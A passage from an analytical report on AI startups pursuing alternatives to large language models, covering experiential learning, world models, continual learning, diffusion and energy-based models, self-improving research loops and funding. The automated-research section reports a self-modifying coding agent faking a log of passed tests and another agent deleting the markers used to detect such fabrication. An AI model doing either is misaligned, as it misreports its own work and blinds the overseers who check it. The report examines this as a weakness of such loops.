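Such a ceiling could arise in two ways. Training a model to predict human text doesn't reward it for ideas that nobody has written down. And when human raters judge a model's answers, training discourages any strategy that the raters underestimate. In Go, for example, a professional rating moves in 2015 might well have marked down the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero later settled on.

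Silver's best-known illustration is a thought experiment he gave to WIRED. He argues that a large language model released in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat would go on believing this, even if it kept improving its own code, unless it could interact with the real world. Silver and Sutton used an earlier version in their paper, in which a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by experiment.

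The thought experiment is a persuasive case for letting a model run experiments, but it has little bearing on whether the model should be pretrained on human text. The flat-earth model fails because it can't observe the world. With a telescope, or reports of ships sinking below the horizon, the same model could discover its error, even though it began with mistaken human text. The Greeks who worked out that the Earth is round did roughly this. They had learned language and geometry from other people, along with many false beliefs, and they used what they had learned to interpret shadows and eclipses. Even a model with no instruments might do better than Silver allows, because some of the observations recorded in old texts contradict the opinions in them.

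The thought experiment also raises a problem for Ineffable's own plan. If engineers in the flat-earth world built a simulator to train a superlearner, they would make the simulated world flat. The agent could experiment for a million simulated years and correctly conclude that its world had an edge. A simulation contains its designers' beliefs about the world just as text does, so an agent that learns inside one still depends partly on human knowledge.

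Another difficulty is that the leading labs no longer rely on human data alone. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which presents a reinforcement-learning system named Dreamer, describes the technique in its introduction as a key way to take language models beyond what their pretraining data demonstrates. Silver and Sutton knew this and were careful to write that imitating humans "in isolation" probably can't reach superhuman intelligence, a claim the leading labs can accept without changing their approach.

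In 2026, systems built on language models, which start from human text, solved major open problems in mathematics. This is the most direct evidence against a ceiling, because Silver and Sutton had named new theorems as an example of insights that existing human data can't capture, and the proof of an open problem isn't in any model's training data.

Silver could answer that reinforcement learning deserves the credit, and he would probably be largely right, since the models had practised on problems with checkable answers, which is learning from experience. But this answer weakens Ineffable's distinctive claim, because it concedes that a model can start with human data and still go beyond it. He could also answer that mathematics is a special case, because people had already posed the problems and a proof is either valid or not. Huang and Lin hope for a system that invents whole branches of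 mathematics that nobody thought to ask about, and a proof of an existing conjecture falls short of that. This second answer is reasonable, but it sets the limit for models that start with human data well above where Silver and Sutton put it in 2025, and nobody has shown that this higher limit exists or where it would be.

### Whether experience is unlimited

Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel, while systems that learn for themselves run on a renewable one and can "learn and learn and learn forever". In Go this was nearly true. The program could generate as many games as its computing power allowed, 29 million in the 40-day run, and its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was, so it never ran out of games hard enough to learn from.

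Go also gives a beginner feedback from the start. Even two players who move at random will finish a game with a winner, so the first games carry some information. Most tasks aren't like this. AlphaProof, for example, writes each step of a proof as a line of text in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. One of the sample steps in Hubert and colleagues' paper is 24 characters long. A program typing at random on a 50-key keyboard would produce that line about once in 6 × 10⁴⁰ attempts. Other useful steps are much shorter, so the odds of making some progress are better than this, but a program that knew no Lean would still wait a very long time for its first reward.

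DeepMind's solution was to use a lot of human data. AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, which Hubert and colleagues call "an essential foundation". It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written. Reinforcement learning began only after that, and the program still needed problems to prove. A language model based on Gemini translated about a million human problems into some 80 million formal ones. Hubert and colleagues explain that self-play couldn't supply these because mathematics has no single starting position from which all others follow, unlike Go, where every game starts from the same empty board.

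Silver and Sutton's account of AlphaProof makes the system look closer to Ineffable's method than it was. They say it was first exposed to around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, but they leave out the 300 billion tokens and the million problems.

AlphaStar also relied on human data at the start. A StarCraft II player commands many units at once with an incomplete view of the map, and the number of possible actions is enormous. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the network first learned to predict human players' actions from recorded games, which gave it a range of human strategies. DeepMind (2019) reported that imitation alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. The agents, all of which had started from human games (DeepMind, 2019), then improved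 by playing one another in a league, and the final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

When Silver's teams moved from Go to harder problems, they went back to human data both times. He would presumably reply that human data was a shortcut, as in his fossil-fuel comparison, and that teams with deadlines take shortcuts. That is partly fair, since before 2017 most people in computer Go would also have called human games essential, and AlphaGo Zero proved them wrong. Reinforcement learning also contributed much of both systems' ability. AlphaProof's success rate on unseen problems rose steadily over about 80,000 chip-days of reinforcement learning, and the program went on to solve three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. But Ineffable still needs a way to get a beginner to its first rewards without human help.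 Starting with motor skills may be the company's answer, since even random actions make a simulated body move, which could earn it some reward.

Sriramagiri and colleagues appeal instead to evolution, which had no intelligence to imitate and still produced minds that do mathematics on about twenty watts. Evolution does show that learning from scratch is possible, but it is a poor guide to the resources required. Twenty watts is the power a finished brain uses, and doesn't account for the billions of years and countless organisms it took to evolve one. Mathematicians don't start from scratch either, since they spend years learning from teachers and books, which are human data.

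Experience in the physical world is also slow. Silver and Sutton point out that a drug trial can't finish overnight, no matter how clever the system that designed the drug is. An agent can gain experience faster in a simulator, but it's hard to build a fast simulator that is faithful to the real world.

### Whether a simulation can be rich enough

Silver and Sutton concede that reinforcement learning in simulation mastered backgammon, poker, Atari games and much else, but its agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Go is the clearest case of a closed problem. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the game they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, which let the program simulate any line of play perfectly; a way to score any final position; the grid shape of the board; and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change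 its meaning. They had to train with a less common scoring system because the usual human ones aren't well defined when a game stops early.

AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on a perfect simulator of Go, which its search used to look ahead. Without the search, its network rated only 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo, and with it the program reached 5,185. The method generalised to chess and shogi, as Silver (2018) reported, and MuZero succeeded without being given the rules, which partly answers the objection that the method needs a perfect simulator. But MuZero still practised in games that a computer ran and scored exactly, and no comparable program exists for economics or biology.

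Sutton himself is now among the sceptics. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant correction. They also call synthetic (computer-generated) data "a big mistake". They propose instead an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. Sutton agrees with Silver about the limits of human data, so his doubts about simulators are harder to dismiss as loyalty to language models.

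Ineffable can reasonably reply that a simulator doesn't need to copy the world if it can teach general abilities. Silver and Sutton cite a hypothesis from an earlier paper they both co-wrote. It holds that even a simple goal can require a wide range of skills if the environment is complex enough, so an agent that learns to pursue the goal well becomes broadly intelligent. Other agents can supply much of that complexity, because even a world with simple physics becomes demanding when it is full of rivals and partners that keep improving. Silver has talked about agents that collaborate, which suggests he has something like this in mind. Huang told WIRED that increasingly sophisticated simulations had helped convince her. Only experiments can show whether any simulation is complex enough for the hypothesis to apply, and so far agents have become very good at the particular games their designers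 gave them.

### Whether the skills would transfer

Silver and Sutton's list of achievements includes a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. OpenAI built it by training the control program in simulation and then running it on a physical hand. But the engineers knew exactly which real task they were preparing for, and varied the simulation so that real conditions would fall within its range. A superlearner would have to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for. The algorithms themselves have also tended to be hard to move from one kind of task to another. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* says that moving reinforcement learning from video games to robots takes "substantial effort, expertise and computational resources" for tuning. Dreamer and DiscoRL both reduce that burden, but they still have to learn each new task.

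Transfer looks most plausible for abilities that don't depend on the details of any one world, such as planning, running a sensible experiment, or mathematics, and least plausible for facts. Huang and Lin ask readers to imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. But physicists had to measure the mass of the electron, because no principle they know of fixes it, and an agent inside a simulator can only measure what the programmers put there. So "all knowledge" can't come from a sealed simulation. The superlearner eventually has to connect to real instruments, and from then on its learning is limited by the speed of real-world measurements.

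Language raises a similar problem. Agents that need to cooperate might well invent a language, but it would not be English, and a system that discovers a new medicine is of little use if it can't describe it to people. It could learn English by talking to people. Silver and Sutton would count that as experience. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though much of that experience is of humans. On this reading, a superlearner could hold millions of conversations, or perhaps even read a library, and still be learning "without human data". Ineffable needs to define the phrase more strictly. If it only rules out a first stage of imitation, the company's approach is closer to the leading labs' than it sounds.

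### Why leave human data out?

Even if all four premises were true, they would imply only that an AI system should learn from experience. To conclude that it should learn from nothing else, Silver needs a fifth premise: that a system which starts with human data and then learns from experience will end up worse than one which starts from scratch.

Silver and Sutton argue that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that a model that imitates human reasoning may inherit its deeply embedded errors. A system that starts with strong human habits may also explore less, because it already has fairly good answers to most questions and little reason to try strange ones. The results of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are consistent with this. Master used the same algorithms as Zero but also learned from human games, and its rating was 327 Elo points lower.

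However, the gap has at least two other possible causes, and learning Go from scratch takes a few days of computing. In tasks where a random beginner would almost never earn a reward, starting from human data might help far more than it hurts. Experience can also correct inherited mistakes, as Silver and Sutton themselves say when they explain how people got beyond animism. Silver's comparison of human data to fossil fuel also supports using human data at the start, since fossil fuel helps build renewable power, as when a diesel lorry delivers parts for a wind turbine.

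A fair test would train two copies of the same system in the same simulated worlds with the same computing power, one starting from human text and the other from scratch, then compare them on problems from outside those worlds. If the copy without human data started behind and then overtook the other, as AlphaGo Zero overtook its counterpart trained on human data on the first day, that would be some evidence for Silver's fifth premise. If the copy with human data kept extending its lead, Ineffable would have spent a lot of money relearning what people already knew.

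## Other technical routes away from today's language models

Most neolabs have a narrower complaint about large language models than Ineffable does. Making such a model usually involves at least four choices: training it mostly on text, having it write its answer one token at a time, fixing its weights (the adjustable settings inside the network) when training ends, and having people decide which research ideas to try next. A lab can reject any one of these choices without rejecting the others, and several labs have taken this approach.

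| Company | Text as the main data | One token at a time | Fixed weights | Research led by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Rejects | Rejects | | |
| World Labs | Rejects | | | |
| Oak Lab | Rejects | | Rejects | |
| Core Automation | | | Rejects | |
| Adaption Labs | | | Works around them | |
| Inception | | Rejects | | |
| Logical Intelligence | | Rejects | | |
| Recursive, Inherent | | | | Rejects |
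| Noeri | | | Works around them | Partly |

A blank means the objection isn't central to the company's public case. The entries for Inception, Logical Intelligence, Recursive and Inherent follow Radical Ventures' classification of neolabs by technique. Radical has invested in some of the companies it classifies, including Inherent and World Labs, and two of its other labels don't match what the labs and their backers say.

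### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to actions. The term covers very different systems, which Fei-Fei Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* sorts into renderers, simulators and planners. Roughly, a renderer produces what an observer would see, a simulator computes the underlying state of the environment, and a planner chooses actions. Li founded World Labs, which mostly builds renderers and is moving towards simulators. AMI wants to build planners, and thinks generating images is the wrong way to do that.

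AMI Labs argues that much of the data from cameras and other sensors is unpredictable, and that generative methods handle it badly. In a remark that IBM quotes from MIT Technology Review, LeCun went further and said that a generative model that tries to predict "every detail of the future" will fail. For example, in a video of a car passing trees on a windy day, a model that has to predict the next frame pixel by pixel must guess the position of every leaf. Because the leaves cover far more of the picture than the car does, most of the training effort goes into predicting details that the model can't get right and that wouldn't be useful anyway.

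In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor network then predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Training doesn't require the embedding to record the leaves, so the encoder can omit them.

The clearest recent demonstration comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*. LeCun is one of the authors, though the paper gives his affiliation as New York University and doesn't mention AMI. Their encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, z. The predictor then produces a forecast ẑ of the next embedding, and training reduces the loss

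L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

where z is now the embedding of the image that really came next, and Z is a whole batch of embeddings. The first term alone would be useless. If the encoder turned every image into the same 192 numbers, the predictor would always be right, and the embeddings would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier JEPAs needed a good deal of machinery to avoid it. SIGReg is a simpler remedy. It projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. A batch of identical embeddings is nothing like a bell curve, so collapse becomes expensive. The constant λ, which sets how much this matters, is the only one that needs careful tuning. The closest earlier method had six.

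The model is trained on recorded images and actions, with no rewards. To plan with it, a program encodes the current image and a picture of the goal. It then samples many random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to forecast where each would lead, and keeps those whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. It samples again near the best ones, and repeats. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again from a new image, because errors add up over a long forecast.

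LeWorldModel has 15 million weights, tiny by current standards, and trains on one chip in a few hours. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a JEPA that relies on a large ready-made image encoder. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a target position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier method. It also beat DINO-WM on Push-T, and it beat both methods on a task with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better on a task with a robot arm and a cube in three dimensions, and both methods did better on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple scene doesn't vary enough to fill a bell curve in 192 dimensions.

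They also borrowed a test from research on infants. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but rose less, and not by a statistically significant amount, when an object suddenly changed colour. So the embedding seems to track where things are more than how they look, which is what JEPA's supporters hope for.

Results on larger models are similar. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-planning model from LeCun's time at Meta, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes. The method is also improving quickly. Six months after LeWorldModel, *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) reported higher average success rates with a version that puts the most useful information in the first few numbers of the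 embedding.

A model that drops details can drop the wrong ones. Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's forecasts back into pictures. The pictures preserved the general layout of the scene but did not fully preserve finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. Unlike the leaves, that angle is quite predictable, and a robot needs it to pick up a cup. Performance levelled off quickly as the researchers enlarged the embedding, so the fix may have to come from the training data or the loss.

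Planning also works only over short horizons so far. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun's answer is to plan in layers, the way a person planning a trip to Paris thinks about trains and flights before which muscles to move. Maes and colleagues list this as future work. The idea seems sensible, but AMI's promise of systems that "reason and plan" depends on it much more than on anything LeWorldModel has achieved.

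World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. A user can give Atlas a few photographs of a room and then move through a generated version of it. The model is an "autoregressive diffusion transformer", meaning it generates its output in sequence, with each part depending on earlier parts, and forms each part by gradually removing noise. So World Labs objects to text as the main data but keeps a fair amount of the methods used for language models, including step-by-step generation and large-scale pretraining.

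Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* reports that, in a comparison of videos in which the user controls the camera, human raters preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 75% of the time and to Seedance 2.5 94% of the time. World Labs ran the comparison itself and published no paper or code with it. More important, the raters judged how the videos looked, so a model could score well even if its physics were quite bad. Li herself warns that a video model can produce gorgeous flames that are physically impossible.

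World Labs has shown a more practical use, in robotics. Atlas reconstructed two large environments, each from 24 frames of phone video, and generated what a simulated robot's cameras would see inside them. This is close to what Ineffable needs, since building simulated worlds by hand is slow. Chris Apps, now at Ineffable, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on Genie, DeepMind's model for generating playable environments. But models like these learn from images and video that people made, so using one would reintroduce human data.

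The chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 16 November 2026, according to Toolradar's *World Labs in the Media*, so World Labs is no longer a neolab. It had released Atlas for general use four days earlier.

Neither company's work has to replace language models to be valuable. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* reports that many researchers expect future systems to combine the two, with a language model for communication and common sense and a world model for memory of space and time. LeCun would presumably think this gives language models too large a role. The leading labs would lose least from such a combination, particularly Google DeepMind, which already builds its own world models.

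### Continual learning

A language model can use new information from a user for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. The developer could keep training the model on new material, but this usually causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the first lesson, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and training settles on the weights (1, 1). In the second, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets the second lesson right but answers 4 to the first. The weights (3, −1) would have satisfied both lessons, but training did not find them because the first lesson was no longer in the training data.

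Forgetting doesn't always mean that a network has run out of room, and Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He said this on a Sequoia Capital podcast, where he and Khurram Javed described their plans for Oak Lab. He also estimated that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, nobody used to think of learning as something that stops.

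The cure Sutton has in mind draws on continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped develop for a different problem called loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this decline in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler linear network. Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training, which is to reset a small fraction of the least-used units to fresh starting values after each example. With this step, the network kept learning, apparently indefinitely.

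This result is striking, but it bears on forgetting only indirectly, because the experiment measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it remembered of the old ones. Resetting units could even make forgetting worse if a rarely used unit is essential for a skill the agent needs once a year. Sutton could reply that the algorithm mostly resets units that contribute little, and that fresh units let the network store new lessons without overwriting old ones. That may be right, but testing it would require training a large network for a long time and then returning it to its earliest tasks.

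An experiment at MIT came closer to such a test with a language model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights on them. The model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without access to the text, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the passages themselves. Models can therefore already learn after release, but retaining what they learn is harder, as this model's accuracy on earlier passages declined when it absorbed new ones.

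Oak Lab says it aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent, and runs on 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts. As well as an advance in learning, the target therefore requires a large advance in hardware or efficiency, which the case for continual backpropagation doesn't provide.

Radical puts Adaption Labs in the same category, which it describes as models that "update weights from streaming experience". Adaption's cofounder Sara Hooker describes nearly the opposite. In an interview for *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026), she asked how to update a model "without touching the weights", and gave two methods. In the first, a large model keeps a collection of adapters, often small models trained separately on small datasets, and picks one to shape its response to each question. In the second,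 dynamic decoding, the system changes the probabilities of possible answers to suit the task. For example, a legal term the model would normally choose 10% of the time might become much more likely in a contract.

Both methods avoid catastrophic forgetting because the core weights don't change, and both cost far less than retraining. But choosing among existing adapters isn't obviously learning. If none of them contains what a new task requires, someone still has to train another. Adaption also wants to build systems that generate the data they need as they go and learn from how people use them, which may fill this gap. For now, it is fairer to describe Adaption's goal as continual adaptation than to count the company as evidence for lifelong changes to the weights.

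Kahn names Core Automation as another company in this area. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, was a senior researcher at OpenAI. He has said he is interested in new methods for systems that learn continuously, but that is too little detail to assess the company's approach.

All these companies face competition from a more conventional approach. A developer can keep a model's weights fixed between releases, give it a searchable store of notes, and release a retrained version every few months. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences. They work less well for skills, just as reading about how to play the violin doesn't teach someone to play it. The commercial case for continual learning therefore depends largely on how many valuable tasks require skills that are hard to convey in notes. Continual learning also has a practical drawback, since a hospital that tests a model in January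 would want to be using the same model in June.

### Diffusion language models

Inception's models are still language models, so any ceiling that human text imposes applies to them too. Their main advantage is speed.

An ordinary language model generates one token at a time and runs its whole network for each. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory 1,000 times, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating. A diffusion model works on many tokens at once. In a common version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the network learns to fill them in. To write an answer, the program starts with a block of gaps. The network proposes a token for every gap, the program keeps the proposals with the highest probability, and the network tries again with those in place. If 50 rounds are enough for 1,000 tokens, the chip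 fetches the weights 50 times. Each round takes more arithmetic than one step of an ordinary model, but the chip has unused capacity for it.

Inception's paper *Mercury* (2025) gives speeds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured on H100 chips. Mercury Coder Mini produced 1,109 tokens a second, and the larger Mercury Coder Small produced 737. Inception said its models were up to ten times as fast as other companies' fast models, at comparable quality. At the higher speed, a 2,000-token program takes less than two seconds. An agent that makes hundreds of model calls would finish its job much sooner, and a model that reasons at length before answering could do more reasoning in the same time.

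The weakness of writing in parallel is that tokens chosen at the same time can clash. Suppose a sentence needs a two-word name of an American city, and the most likely answers are New York and Los Angeles. If the network fills both gaps at once and independently, it can write "New Angeles". An ordinary model avoids this because it has already written "New" when it chooses the next word. A diffusion model can avoid it by filling fewer gaps per round or, in methods that allow it, by revising earlier choices, but extra rounds reduce its speed advantage. The comparison in *Mercury* is also with models built for speed. It shows that diffusion can compete with those models, but provides much less evidence about whether it can match the strongest models on hard problems.

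Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs, also demonstrated an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. If diffusion proves to be the better way to generate text, a company with more data and chips can adopt it fairly easily, because most of the other steps in building a model stay the same.

### Energy-based models

Logical Intelligence has a deeper objection to writing one token at a time. According to Radical, supporters of energy-based models think that step-by-step generation from probabilities is structurally unsuited to problems whose answers must be verifiably right. Gamble quotes LeCun making a similar complaint, that language models have no real ability to search for an answer and that making them write out their reasoning is a very inefficient substitute.

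An energy-based model gives every complete candidate answer a number, called its energy, which is lower for better answers. To answer a question, the program searches for the candidate with the lowest energy.

Suppose three meetings, A, B and C, have to be scheduled at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock. The penalty is 1 point of energy if A isn't at 9, 5 points if B isn't at 9, and 3 points if C doesn't come straight after B.

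| Order | A not at 9 | B not at 9 | C not straight after B | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

A program that scheduled the meetings in alphabetical order, giving each the best free slot, would put A at 9 and could then get the energy no lower than 5. A search over whole schedules can start from that schedule and improve it. Swapping A and B lowers the energy to 4, and then swapping A and C lowers it to 1, the lowest possible. Energies also translate into probabilities, in proportion to e^(−energy), which gives the best schedule about 93% and the next best about 5%.

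A person wrote the penalties in this example, but in an energy-based model a neural network has to learn them, which is much harder. Training has to lower the energy of good answers and raise it for all the others, but 20 meetings can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The network will never be trained on most of them, so it may assign low energy to some nonsensical answers. The search can also get stuck at an answer that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

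Energy-based models are an old idea, and the leading labs have tried them. OpenAI's *Implicit generation and generalization methods for energy-based models*, from 2019, reported progress on stable training and images competitive with those from the main rival method of the day. It also noted that an energy-based model can use more computing power to keep refining an answer, which is what attracts people now. The documentation for Artifex, a software library for generative models, describes a quiet period from 2020 to 2023 and a revival since 2024. Some of the newer methods combine energies with diffusion language models, so the categories in investors' maps overlap. JEPA planning is similar, because it searches for the actions that minimise one number, the distance to the goal.

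In January 2026, Logical Intelligence demonstrated its first energy-based model, Kona, on Sudoku puzzles, which it solved much faster than leading language models. Sudoku suits the method because the rules are strict, a wrong early digit ruins everything after it, and a solver can judge the whole grid at once. For the same reasons, ordinary software with no neural network solves Sudoku in a fraction of a second. The demonstration supports the claim that language models are poorly suited to such puzzles, but businesses can often solve problems of this kind with conventional software already. Logical Intelligence needs problems where the rules are too vague to write down but the answer still has to be right.

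Gladstone and colleagues tested the energy-based approach on language in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025). They trained networks to score a possible continuation of a text and then improve it step by step. As data, computing power and model size increased, performance improved up to 35% faster than with a standard language-model design, and extra computing during answering helped 29% more. Those rates would be very valuable if they held at full scale. But the models had fewer than a billion weights, and many promising designs have lost their advantage when scaled from that size to the size of a commercial model.

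LeCun's complaint about search also looks weaker than it did, because a model that writes one token at a time can still search by writing an attempt, checking it, and starting again. The systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 worked this way, using proof-checking software as an exact test. A learned energy is only another network's estimate of whether an answer is good, so low energy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Energy-based models might still find good candidates with less computation than a language model uses in trial and error, which is a more modest and testable claim.

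Radical's other example of this route is Flapping Airplanes, but the label seems to be wrong, because neither of two pieces by the lab's backers mentions energy-based models. *Taking Flight*, the January 2026 announcement by co-lead investor Index Ventures, describes a lab that wants models to need far less data and values not "being locked into a single technical path from day one". In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn, another backer, expects the lab to take inspiration from how efficiently living things learn and to bet in a variety of directions.

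The founders' later statements point even further away from energy-based models. Cahn had argued that the bottleneck was data, not computing power. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October cofounder Asher Spector expected shortages of both, and that the company was writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Spector said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be worth a great deal. Energy-based models could be one of the lab's several bets, but counting its $1 billion round as money for them means relying on Radical alone, against the founders and two investors who know the company. Flapping Airplanes also doesn't fit any column of the table at the start of this section, because it objects to how much data and computing today's models need rather than to a particular method.

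### Automated AI research

Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent want AI models to do the research. According to Radical, their models would propose improvements to their own networks, to the systems around them, or even to the organisation that builds them, and each generation would build on the last. Recursive is a different company from Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design startup in Radical's portfolio.

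In the basic loop, a program proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if the result is better, and repeats. In most recent systems, a language model writes each change as computer code. DiscoRL, the learning rule that a computer discovered with Oh and Silver's team at DeepMind, came from a similar loop that used calculus instead of proposals to find each change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name, shows what the loop can do. It began as a simple coding agent that could edit its own code. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, had it propose and write a change to itself, tested the new version on programming problems, and added that version to the archive if it still worked. Keeping earlier agents helps because a change that looks unhelpful at first sometimes leads to a good one. The best agent's score rose from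 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another benchmark.

The agents improved a good deal, but the language model inside them stayed the same. They got better tools for editing files and better ways of reviewing several attempts, which help a fixed model do more. Such improvements probably have a limit. Changing the model itself would require a training run for every serious test, and coming up with ideas faster wouldn't shorten a large run, which takes weeks or months. Researchers usually test on small models first, which is much faster, but ideas that work on small models don't always work on large ones.

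A loop that tests many changes can also produce misleading scores. If an agent has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 benchmark questions correctly, its score will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points through luck. If the program then tests 100 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will look about 9 points better than it is, and the program will keep it. Retesting the winners on fresh questions fixes this but takes extra work. Cheating is harder to fix. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine faked a log showing that it had run its software tests and passed them. In another case, an agent removed the markers that researchers relied on to detect such fabrications. A loop rewards whatever raises the score, so the quality of its results is limited by the quality of the test.

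Because language models usually propose the changes, this route works better as they improve, which makes it nearly the opposite of a bet against them. This favors the leading labs, which also want to automate research and have the strongest models, often months before anyone else can use them. A startup could still win by building a better loop, or by trying changes that a large lab would find too disruptive to its existing products. Either way, it would have to stay ahead of competitors who can copy the loop as soon as they understand it.

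Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors in 2026, has a more limited aim. Dina (2026) explains in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that the company's software studies how a business works, then changes the instructions, tools, choice of model for each step and sometimes the models themselves. It works with existing models, and a person approves each change, much as programmers review one another's code. The idea came partly from a Stanford microbiology and immunology team that wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. Yejin Choi, a co-founder, says that a small model that learned to use other models beat GPT-5 on the team's work.

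Noeri hopes its AI will form hypotheses and run experiments with scientists. For now, its "self-improving" system improves how a customer uses AI, and people still approve the changes. This makes it less ambitious than Recursive or Inherent, but much easier to judge, because a customer can compare the bill and the error rate before and after.

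## Which labs raised the money in 2025 and 2026

Noeri raised $110 million, roughly what Mistral raised in 2023 when it set the European seed record. By 2026 that was a small round for a neolab. Ineffable, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) and Flapping Airplanes each raised at least $1 billion in a single round that year, though none had a product.

The table below covers only closed rounds, in which the investors have signed and committed their money. Before a round closes, its size and price can change, and some talks end without a deal. Many of the older figures come from Kate Clark's January 2026 article, which Low reprinted. Fortune (2026) covers Ricursive Intelligence, the chip-design startup. Pipeline Road's *AI Companies Dominate Largest Seed Rounds in Recent Months* (2026), which passes on Crunchbase News data, covers Unconventional AI, a San Francisco company that designs energy-efficient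 circuits modelled on biological neurons.

| Lab | Founder and former employer or university | Money raised | Valuation | Departs from LLMs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | 2025: about $2 billion; July 2026: reportedly $5 billion | 2025: $32 billion; 2026: undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | July 2025: $2 billion; March 2026: undisclosed | 2025: $12 billion post-money | No |
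| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, Google DeepMind | October 2025: $2 billion | $8 billion | No |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | December 2026: reportedly $1.2 billion | – | Probably not |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, Stanford | January 2026: $180 million; October 2026: $1 billion | $1.5 billion, then $6 billion | Unclear |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | April 2026: $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion post-money | Yes |
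| AMI | Yann LeCun, Meta | March 2026: $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion pre-money | Yes |
| Humans& | Eric Zelikman, xAI | January 2026: $480 million | $4.48 billion | Probably not |
| Unconventional AI | Naveen Rao, Databricks | December 2025: $475 million | – | Changes the chips |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, Google DeepMind | January 2026: $300 million | – | Designs chips |
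| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus, OpenAI | September 2025: $300 million | – | Partly |
| Noeri | Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, Stanford | November 2026: $110 million | Undisclosed | No |
| Adaption Labs | Sara Hooker, Cohere | February 2026: $50 million | Undisclosed | Adapts them |
| Inception | Stefano Ermon, Stanford | November 2025: $50 million | – | No, but an unusual kind |

A dash marks a missing figure. Reflection, Humans&, Periodic, Ricursive and Unconventional AI may have raised more since the dates shown. The table omits World Labs, Recursive Superintelligence, Core Automation and Oak Lab for lack of confirmed sums.

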